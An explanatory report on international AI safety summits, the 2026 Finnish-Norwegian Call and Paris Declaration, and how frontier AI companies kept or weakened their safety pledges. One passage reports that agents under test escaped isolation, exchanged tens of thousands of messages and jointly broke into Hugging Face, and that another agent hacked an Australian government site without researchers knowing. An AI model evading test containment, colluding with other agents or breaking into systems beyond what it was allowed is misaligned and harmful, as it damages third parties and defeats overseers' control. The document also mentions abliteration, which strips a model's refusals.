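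By February 2026, 22 countries and the UN children's agency UNICEF had endorsed the Commons, according to CPPR. The 22 included Brazil, France, Japan, Nigeria and the United Kingdom, but not the United States, and made up about a quarter of the countries that endorsed the declaration.

The Commons could be useful to governments with few AI specialists. CPPR gives the example of Nigeria or Tanzania wanting to check whether an AI system it is buying treats people fairly. With shared benchmarks, its officials would not have to design the tests themselves. CPPR also warns that the Commons may achieve little if it remains a repository and nobody agrees to audit the systems in use.

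The open repository does not replace the threshold plan, because benchmarks produce scores but do not determine which scores are too high. It is also poorly suited to some of the tests that mattered most in Seoul. A detailed set of questions about making biological weapons, for example, could help an attacker, so safety institutes have good reason to restrict access to it.

The name is easy to confuse with that of the Global AI Impact Commons, another New Delhi project. In The Decoder's *At New Delhi summit, India pushes for a "Global AI Commons"*, Abhishek Singh, the head of India's AI mission, described the Impact Commons as a repository of use cases in important sectors. It contains examples of AI used in fields such as health and farming, not safety tests.

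### The dispute over the change of agenda

Some critics concluded that the summits had abandoned safety, the subject governments created them to address. The leaked draft of the Paris Statement had drawn the same complaint before the meeting. The British government said afterwards that it had not signed partly because the text did not go far enough on national security, according to Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India. The American vice-president, JD Vance, by contrast, dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in his speech at the summit.

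Tejas Bharadwaj, one of the Carnegie authors, counted 15 references to AI safety in the main Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul's, 6 in Paris's and none in New Delhi's. The count fell at each summit, but it is a crude measure of what governments promised. One of the Paris references is just the name of the Bletchley summit. The Seoul figure covers the leaders' declaration, which does not mention thresholds, and excludes the ministers' statement, which has the strongest safety clause of all.

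The Indian hosts replied that the earlier agenda had neglected most of the world. Prime Minister Narendra Modi said in New Delhi that AI should be a means of "inclusion and empowerment, especially in the Global South", according to Mint's *India pitches inclusive AI roadmap to the world*. At a UN meeting in Geneva that July, Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, said that countries in the Global South must close their "glaring capacity gaps" before they could take a meaningful part in governing AI, according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026).

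Many other governments had similar concerns. According to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), the agenda changed because many countries wanted to benefit from AI and feared that economic barriers, regulation or unsuitable systems would shut them out. Jibu Elias, a researcher who has worked with the Indian government, linked access to safety, arguing that if a few companies control frontier AI, they may end up controlling its safety norms too.

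The Paris summit's statement is the best evidence of its hosts' priorities. In it, participants stressed the urgent need to reduce inequalities and help developing countries build AI capacity. They also addressed AI's effects on jobs and energy use, which people were already beginning to feel, and noted that no earlier summit had discussed energy. Many participants at Bletchley had also wanted present harms on the agenda.

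These are good reasons to add subjects to the agenda, but adding them did not require dropping thresholds. The Seoul ministers had put safety, innovation and inclusivity in one document and called them interrelated goals. France, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had all endorsed it. A common threshold might even be most useful to countries that cannot test frontier models themselves, since they could rely on a limit that better-equipped institutes checked.

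The argument about capacity is a stronger defence of the Trusted AI Commons. A government with no testers cannot apply a risk threshold and has little basis for judging one that richer countries propose. Officials with a small budget may also reasonably spend it on harms they can already see before they turn to the risk of a biological attack.

In New Delhi, governments mostly "take note of" voluntary projects on access and skills. The new agenda therefore brought no firmer promises on development, such as cheaper computing power, than on limiting dangerous models.

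Safety was still discussed at the New Delhi summit, where the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio presented the latest International AI Safety Report. According to Brookings, the report covers dangerous-capability thresholds and "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises to take certain precautions if a model reaches a given level of capability. Scientists were thus still working on the question of thresholds raised in Seoul, although the declaration that governments endorsed in New Delhi left it out.

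## The autumn 2026 declarations on common standards and outside checks

Seven months after the New Delhi summit, governments took up the testing of dangerous models again in two texts, neither of them a treaty. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", an appeal for mandatory testing, common standards and the study of a new international institution. On 9 November a smaller group of governments signed the Paris Declaration with AI companies.

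### The incidents of summer 2026

In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the leaders wrote that AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards and broken into real-world systems. They did not name a company, but the best-known case involved OpenAI. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) when some of them broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates frontier models, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

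Another case became public too late to have prompted the Call. On 24 September, 444's *A nagy AI-cégek figyelmeztették a világ vezetői hatalmait* (2026) reported that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian government website. OpenAI informed the Australian government months later, by writing to a general email address. By the time of the Paris meeting, governments had recent examples of both a failed test and slow incident reporting.

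### The leaders' three requests

Finnish president Alexander Stubb and Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre presented the Call in New York during the high-level week of the UN General Assembly. With them, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had endorsed it. In the launch statement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), Stubb said that countries could respond to AI by competing, cooperating or withdrawing, and that cooperation was the right choice. Støre wanted the most advanced models to develop only at a pace that kept them under control.

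The leaders asked companies for transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. Evaluators should have enough access to assess the risks. A tester who can only type questions into a finished product learns little about how the model behaves without its filters or how the company's own staff use it.

It is unclear who would make the testing mandatory, because only a government can create a legal duty and the leaders did not ask governments for a law on testing. Testing before deployment would also not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test. To prevent such attacks, companies need secure test environments that outsiders check.

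The leaders wanted governments and regional organisations to have common standards and shared reporting of serious safety incidents. They also wanted countries in all regions to have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.

In their most ambitious request, the leaders asked UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. The leaders did not propose any thresholds or choose anyone to set them, and the institution could not call a meeting without thresholds. It would also need someone to test each new frontier model, including unreleased ones, and report the results quickly, and the states it convened could still decide not to act.

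Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that the Call does not create a UN agency or a testing regime. The Call also does poorly on the five questions for reading a declaration, because the leaders ask others to act and announce no action of their own. Most of them lead governments that belong to the UN, so Norway and Finland, for example, could have promised to put a resolution on the institution before the General Assembly by a certain date.

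António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, supported the request to explore creating an institution. According to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026), he also welcomed a brief on AI safety and loss of human control that the UN's scientific panel on AI published the same day. His support helps the proposal, but member states would have to create and fund the institution.

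### The undertakings in Paris

French president Emmanuel Macron hosted the November meeting at the Élysée Palace, on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 people took part, many by video. The meeting continued talks that political leaders and AI companies had held at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026).

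The copy from the Government of the Netherlands contains these undertakings:

| Subject | Who | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Common framework for evaluating models and managing risks | Policy makers, researchers and developers | "are committed to establishing" |
| Evaluation results in a standard format, and a public repository | All signatories | "agree to publish", but only "non-sensitive findings" |
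| Safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | All signatories | "commit to ensure strict compliance" |
| Liability for large-scale damage | Policy makers | "recognize the need" for clear legal frameworks |
| Models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | "commit to disclose" |
| Evaluation by qualified outsiders | Developers | commit to support it "where appropriate" |
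| Ways to shut down models | Developers | "commit to implement", for operations "within their control" |
| Removal of a model's safeguards by others | Developers | "acknowledge the risk" |
| Internal governance with independent oversight | Developers | "are committed to working on" it |
| Reporting of serious incidents | All signatories | "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements |
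| Protected channels for whistleblowers | Policy makers | "commit to offer" |

The common framework would focus on misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on models that escape human control. The Seoul ministers had left cyberattacks out of their two examples of severe risk. Technical standards and evaluation tools would support the framework, but the signatories did not mention thresholds and, like the countries at Bletchley, set no pass mark.

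There were other signs that countries might not fully share the framework. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). No official EU representative took part, as Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* noted, although the EU already has binding rules for the most advanced models. If the signatories develop standards without the EU, developers may have to follow two sets.

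"Strict compliance" is the firmest phrase in the declaration, but its effect depends on national law and policy. If a country's authorities have not set or recognised any safety standards, companies there have nothing to comply with. The authorities could also recognise a standard written by the industry itself. Where good standards exist, the clause does provide for outside checks on companies by national authorities and independent evaluators, but it provides for no outside checks on governments.

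The clause on outside evaluation is looser. Developers support such evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that currently gives outside testers a few days with a nearly finished model could keep doing so, and it would be hard to show that it had broken its commitment.

Developers made a clearer promise about shutting models down, since it also applies "during training and internal use". It would cover a test like the one in July, unlike the Seoul ministers' promise on national rules. But a shutdown mechanism helps only if someone knows when to use it, and according to 444, the OpenAI agents launched their attack without the researchers' knowledge. The declaration is weaker on monitoring, because developers only "recognize the importance" of watching for new capabilities in real time.

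Developers also cannot shut down copies of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Users can alter the model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, a technique known as "abliteration". Developers acknowledged this risk but wanted to preserve the benefits of open models for research and safety, and they promised no particular safeguard.

The signatories saw value in agreeing on how to classify incidents and in promptly sharing information about serious ones. How an incident is classified determines who finds out about it. If a company regarded the break-in at Hugging Face as a cyberattack, it might tell the police. If it regarded the break-in as a loss of control, it might tell an AI safety institute, and if it regarded it as a failed test, it might tell nobody. The signatories also saw value in exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", but they did not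 promise to create one.

Policy makers' most concrete promise was that whistleblowers should be able to report systemic risks confidentially and without retaliation. The clause would get three of the five points because it names who must act, uses a firm verb and describes something an outsider could look for. It has no deadline and no outside checker.

Press accounts made some undertakings sound stronger than they were in the declaration. ABC Color reported that policy makers had committed to clarifying liability, but in the declaration they only recognise a need for clearer liability rules. The newspaper also reported that developers would inform the public about their models, but the developers do not specify who will receive their disclosures.

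The copies of the declaration also differ on one important word. The French and Dutch versions list "verification" among the areas that urgently need results, but the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada does not. The Canadian page seems to have gone online before the French one, so its wording may come from an earlier draft. The difference does not affect any promise, because the sentence only summarises the day's discussions.

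None of the undertakings has a deadline, and the signatories did not agree to meet again or review their progress. They left the declaration open to new endorsements. The closest thing to a follow-up may be Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. According to Libnanews, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, took part in the meeting and planned to make AI a priority of the presidency. Discussing the subject in the G20, which includes the United States and China, would involve a larger group but make agreement harder.

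The signatories mentioned the Call as part of the groundwork for their declaration but did not take up its proposal for an international institution. Of the six governments on the Canadian list, all but France had endorsed the Call seven weeks earlier. The declaration does not explain the change, but the governments may have accepted weaker wording so that companies would sign the same text, or to leave room for governments that opposed an institution.

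### Reactions in Washington, Beijing and the companies

The United States had rejected international control of AI before the Paris meeting. President Donald Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reported. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that fast progress was no reason to pause AI or restrict it through new global structures. He warned against letting international dialogue "drift towards global governance", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*.

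Kratsios instead wanted governments to develop their own expertise and institutions and to share best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Much of the Paris Declaration is compatible with this, since it relies on national authorities and existing arrangements. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris meeting, but the United States did not sign.

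China signed neither text, but its officials objected more to American dominance than to international rules. On 14 September, after the heads of several American AI companies called for slower development, a foreign ministry spokesperson criticised "fear-mongering" and "vicious competition", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). The next day he argued that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone and that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026).

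At the Security Council, the Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation and emergency response mechanisms. He also accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony". The Call seems to fit China's preference for working through the UN better than the Paris Declaration does, since the declaration came from a group invited by France. But that preference does not commit China to letting outsiders examine its models.

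Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, had asked the Security Council for several of the measures that later appeared in the Paris Declaration. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and a fast system for reporting incidents. Amodei proposed systems that would let states assess frontier models, along with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

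Both companies signed in Paris, as did Microsoft and Mistral AI, but Google and Meta had not signed by 10 November. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text was too weak, according to Stanciuc.

### The case for an international body

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (News, 2026). The IAEA, which began work in 1957, has inspectors who check that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons.

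Supporters of a similar body for AI point out that the risks cross borders. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a treaty proposal, argues that governments may therefore be unable to protect their own citizens unless they cooperate. The hacked Australian website is a small example, because Australia has no authority over how an American company trains and tests its agents.

Competition is another argument for a common standard. A government that requires strict tests may fear that its companies will fall behind or that foreign developers will release their models elsewhere first. Each government then has a reason to wait for the others, even if all of them would prefer strict tests. Guterres warned of "a race to the bottom on AI safety", Asianet Newsable reported in *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). A common standard would remove the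 reason to wait, provided the main competitors accepted it and could see that the others were following it.

Governments can already meet to discuss AI without a new institution, as the Security Council did in 2023, 2024 and 2026. But the council has no staff who can test a model, so it depends on companies and its own members to tell it when a danger has appeared. Both have a stake in the companies' success. A technical body could give the council a more independent warning.

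### Objections and replies

The comparison with the IAEA has limits. *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023), a working paper from the United Nations University, argued that governments could not simply copy an existing institution. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and seal containers, while a model is a file that someone can copy or alter without leaving much trace. The paper also pointed out that a few companies, mostly American, held most of the safety expertise and compute. Expertise is less concentrated in those companies than in 2023 because several governments have set up AI safety institutes, which could lend staff to an international body.

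The IAEA also had a serious failure before 1991, when its inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme, mainly because they visited sites Iraq had declared. An AI body that examined only the models companies chose to show it would have the same weakness, and companies often use their best models internally before releasing them.

The American government's main objection is sovereignty. Kratsios told the Security Council that his government's primary responsibility was to make AI benefit American citizens and to protect their liberty. But the Call did not propose a body that could forbid anything. The institution it proposed might resemble the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common standards but allows a country to depart from one if it reports the difference. Such a body would take little sovereignty from its members, but it also could not stop a government that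 allowed a dangerous model.

Kratsios also argued that governments could not effectively regulate a technology they did not yet fully understand, according to 444. This is a good argument against fixing detailed limits in a treaty now, but a poor one against sharing incident reports, because governments would learn from them how models fail. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, asked the council for a common definition of incidents and a shared reporting mechanism. Governments could adopt both without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

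Secrecy is harder to deal with. Thorough evaluators may need to see a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the results of weapons-related tests. A thief could use the weights to copy the model, and a terrorist might learn from the results. States would also worry about spying, with some reason. In 1999 American newspapers reported that United States intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi leadership. China and the United States would be very unlikely to let foreign inspectors into their best laboratories without strong protection against spying.

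One answer is to have national institutes test the models while the international body checks their methods and receives only their conclusions. The most sensitive information would then stay within each country. But other countries would have to trust an institute that answers to the government of the country whose companies it examines.

Governments would also have to act much faster than they usually do. Almost four years passed between President Eisenhower's December 1953 proposal for a nuclear agency and the start of the IAEA, and AI developers release several generations of models in that much time. Negotiators could reduce the delay by putting the procedure in a treaty and leaving technical limits to a body that can update them. The 1987 Montreal Protocol works partly this way, since its members can tighten limits on listed ozone-damaging chemicals without ratifying each change. This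 would speed up later updates, but the first agreement would still take time.

The refusal of leading states is probably the biggest obstacle. Without American consent, an international body would have no legal right to inspect most of the leading AI companies. Other governments could make testing a condition for selling models in their countries, but a company could avoid the test by using a model only internally. The July attack came from agents that OpenAI was still testing.

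Supporters can reply that institutions often start without some important states. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and China and France, which both had nuclear weapons, joined only in 1992. But the United States and the Soviet Union had led the negotiations and were parties from the beginning. An AI body without either the United States or China would have a much weaker start.

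After Trump met Chinese president Xi Jinping in September, the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the first talks due in November. Bessent mentioned agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities as possible subjects, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. About a week after the meeting, Trump nevertheless rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

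In November, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans must take part in decisions on major military operations involving AI, according to Sada El-Balad's *بيسنت*. Washington's opposition to global governance therefore does not rule out narrow agreements with Beijing. These could cover most developers of frontier AI without a new institution, but other countries would have no say in the terms and no right to see any test results.

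## What companies promised at the summits, and whether they kept it

Companies made their main promises at three summits. At Bletchley, they joined a loose arrangement on testing. In Seoul, they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are much more detailed. In New Delhi, they agreed to share data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. Most of the evidence on whether companies kept their promises is about the Seoul commitments.

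### The testing arrangement at Bletchley

In the chair's statement of 2 November 2023 on safety testing, published by the UK government, the participants agreed that developers were responsible for designing and carrying out safety tests. Governments recognised that they had a growing role in making sure that outsiders also tested frontier models before and after release. They planned to share the results, where safe, with other countries where the models would be used.

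No company promised in that statement to give a government its model before release. But British plans depended on such access, because the first task of the UK's AI Safety Institute was to prepare to test the models due out the following year. Many people came to believe that companies had promised this access. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before deployment. It also cited a late April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet done so.

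Three of the companies broke no promise if the published statement was the whole agreement, but they were slow to honour any firmer commitment they had made in private. Access seems to have improved later, since Google said in August 2025 that the British institute had tested its Gemini 2.5 models.

### What the companies signed in Seoul

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. The copy in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA joined later. The UK government added signatories to the official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February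 2025, three days before the Paris summit.

The 20 signatories are more varied than the companies at the Bletchley session on testing. They include three Chinese developers (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI) and two from the United Arab Emirates (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute). Two other important Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, did not sign.

The text has eight numbered commitments:

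| No. | What the company will do | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|
| I | Assess the risks of its frontier models, including before release | Before and during training only "as appropriate" |
| II | Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, explain them and give examples | The company sets them, with input from its home government "as appropriate" |
| III | Explain how safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds | The company chooses the safeguards |
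| IV | Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold | The company judges how much risk remains |
| V | Keep investing in its ability to do all this | No amount |
| VI | Carry out commitments I–V and assign staff and resources | Only internal review |
| VII | Be open with the public about how it is carrying them out | Exceptions for risky or commercially sensitive information |
| VIII | Explain how outsiders help to assess its risks, its framework and whether it follows that framework | "If at all" |

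The companies also affirmed good practices, such as testing models for severe risks, encouraging outsiders to report flaws, and publicly reporting what their models can and cannot do.

The companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit to show how they had met the commitments. This promise would score four points on the five questions for reading a declaration if they were applied to companies. It names who must act, uses a firm verb, describes a document that an outsider can look for, and sets a deadline, but it doesn't provide for an outside checker. The governments' plan to propose thresholds also scored four points and had the same deadline.

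Under commitment VII, companies should give trusted parties the details they cannot publish. The text mentions "their respective home governments or appointed body". A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, so Britain's institute has no clear claim to information from an American developer unless the developer or the American government agrees.

### The promise to stop

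Commitment IV has the strongest wording. In it, the companies commit, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep its risks below the thresholds.

Suppose a company decides that a model would be intolerable if it enabled untrained people to grow a dangerous virus. Its testers find that a new model can do this, so the company adds filters and repeats the tests. If it concludes that the remaining risk is below its threshold, it can release the model. If no safeguard works well enough, it has to stop developing the model, even during training, so the promise also covers models that a company uses only internally.

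However, the company itself sets the threshold, designs the tests and decides whether the safeguards are adequate. If it set a very high threshold, its models might never reach it. The signatories agreed that it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has crossed a threshold, but they did not assign that assessment to anyone outside the company.

The companies also wrote that their approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", might evolve, and that they would publicly explain why if so. Since the promise to stop is in paragraph IV, a company could argue that it may drop the promise if it explains why. But the clause begins "Given the evolving state of the science in this area", which suggests that the companies had better methods in mind. On that reading, a company cannot use the clause to justify weakening its promise because of competition. It is unclear from the text which reading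 is right.

### How many companies published on time

By March 2025, the month after the deadline, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Probably 11 of them met the deadline. An earlier version of METR's list of published frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes the same companies except NVIDIA, which it lists as not yet having published. One of the 11, xAI, had published only a draft.

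Later counts differ on how many companies failed to publish. A later version of METR's list names six: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) puts the number at eight. The two extra companies are probably IBM and Samsung. IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices and Samsung published a framework for on-device AI, but METR counts neither document as a framework for severe risks.

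None of the three Chinese signatories published a framework, and neither did Mistral AI, the only European company among the 20.

Companies still did better than governments, which had published no joint proposal on thresholds by the same date. The pledge was only partly responsible, because several developers had begun to publish such policies in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. The pledge probably had more influence on companies that had no policy at the time.

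### What reviewers found in the frameworks

A company can meet the deadline with a poor framework, so the number of frameworks published is only a first measure. Two recent reviews looked at the frameworks' content.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is an assessment of all 12 published frameworks, done for SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. It scored each framework on 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. A framework scored 0% on a criterion the company did not mention and 100% for an exemplary treatment. Wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will".

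The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is the more recent review. Seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F on six subjects, including safety frameworks, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Each expert decided how to weigh the evidence, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Stelling and colleagues: overall score | Future of Life Institute: grade for safety frameworks |
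|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | Not graded |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | D |
| NVIDIA | 16% | Not graded |
| Magic | 11% | Not graded |
| Naver | 10% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 8% | Not graded |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | No framework | D- |
| Mistral AI | No framework | F |

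The median score in the SaferAI review was 18%. These scores do not measure compliance with the Seoul commitments, because the companies never promised to match the nuclear industry. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational, and they calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from what companies chose to promise. But a company with less capable models can more easily make bold promises, because it is less likely to have to act on them.

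Some findings relate directly to the Seoul text. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50% on explaining how they decide whether to proceed with a model. But executives usually make the final decision, and no company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

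Both reviews have important limits. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so they could not tell whether a company did more or less than it had written down. They checked whether a framework described a process, but not whether the process was good. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

The Future of Life Institute had a wider range of evidence, including a survey that five of the nine companies answered, but it could not verify what companies said about themselves. It is also a campaigning organisation, and its chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The two reviews are not fully independent, since the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence. Their agreement that Anthropic and OpenAI have the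 strongest frameworks is therefore weaker confirmation than two independent reviews would provide.

Neither review can show whether companies follow their frameworks in practice. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) says this is often unclear and recommends that outsiders check. Anthropic and G42 had promised such checks by then, but Anthropic's reviewers would check only whether staff had followed the procedures, not whether the resulting decisions were safe.

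### Frameworks that became weaker

Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were studying them. One of them, xAI, committed in its February 2025 draft to having outside testers check its safeguards. In the final version, from August, it wrote only that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. It also removed the draft's specific capability thresholds. In July, it had released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on cyber tests.

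The order of events raises the suspicion that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4, but does not prove it. The Seoul commitments required companies to explain changes of approach publicly, and the reviewers found no clear justification for this one.

Google DeepMind made some thresholds vaguer in version 3.0 of its framework. It had previously described one dangerous capability as speeding up AI research substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. The new version compared the speed only with "historical rates". It also let the company consider how much risk a model would add to what competitors' models already posed. The reviewers again found no clear justification. But the Future of Life Institute credited the same version with covering manipulation, misalignment and the company's internal use of its models.

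If every company measures risk against its competitors, one company's lower standard gives the rest a reason to lower theirs. The argument for measuring risk this way is that withholding one more model may protect nobody if the dangerous capability is already widely available.

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a "preview" in late March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. It published a six-page card three weeks later and a longer report in late June. On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

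Their open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". The signatories also complained that the first card contained little about outside testing and that Google would not confirm whether the British institute had taken part. They asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to say which outside testers examined the model and when.

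Google replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. It said its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, underwent rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers". That answered the question about the British institute, but Google did not say when the tests had taken place.

The Seoul text gives the parliamentarians a weaker case than their letter suggests. Google promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and limitations and to explain how outsiders were involved, but the text sets no deadline for either, so Google could publish months after release and still claim to have kept its promise. The late report also does not show that Google tested the model late. Commitment I required Google to assess the risks before deployment, and nobody produced evidence that it had failed to do so.

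The letter is more persuasive about the purpose of the commitments. A safety report is most useful when people are deciding whether to rely on a model, and by late June they had been using this model for three months. If a company can postpone its report by calling a release a preview, the promise of transparency loses much of its value.

Google had made a clearer promise at the White House in July 2023. According to Fortune (2025), it agreed to publish reports for all major public releases of models more powerful than the best then available. That pledge was also voluntary, and it almost certainly covered Gemini 2.5 Pro.

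Other signatories also disclosed little. Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because some other OpenAI models did better on many benchmarks. The Seoul commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so OpenAI had an arguable case that they didn't apply to GPT-4.1.

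### Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework, on 24 February 2026, a few days after the New Delhi summit. Under the old policy, each level of capability required particular safeguards. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic had written that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, called the new version the policy's most significant update yet. Stelling and colleagues noted that it no longer commits Anthropic to pause unilaterally.

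Anthropic (2026) said it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years of use, and that the new version would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The argument about competition was that a pause by one company would achieve little while others continued.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, adds that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Stelling and colleagues quote a supporting passage from the old policy, in which Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones.

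Critics replied that Anthropic had encouraged people to expect more. One commenter wrote under a copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. The employee who wrote the post conceded that it had been easy to get that impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it.

The argument about competition is stronger for some risks than for others. If a criminal can get the same help from a competitor's model, Anthropic's pause would do little to prevent an attack. But a pause removes the danger of Anthropic losing control of a model in its own laboratory, whatever its competitors do. A promise to pause is also most valuable when it is hard to keep, and one that lapses whenever competitors press ahead will rarely apply in a fast-moving industry.

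Anthropic's openness counts in its favour. It gave extensive public reasons for the change, as the Seoul commitments required. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought the company was giving up on hard commitments but considered it more honest to do so officially than to break them silently later. Anthropic followed the procedure for changing a framework better than xAI or Google DeepMind, but it gave up a more important promise. Whether it broke the Seoul commitment to stop depends on how one reads the clause on evolving approaches. A company would be doing what commitment IV rules out if it kept developing a model because competitors were continuing to develop theirs, even though its safeguards could not keep the risk below its own threshold.

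The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. It still gave Anthropic the highest grade for safety frameworks, but recommended that the company restore its pledge.

The institute also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under verifiable terms. Anthropic and OpenAI had not defined what would trigger such a pause or who would decide when it ended. Companies cannot meet those conditions by themselves, so a promise each once made alone now depends largely on governments.

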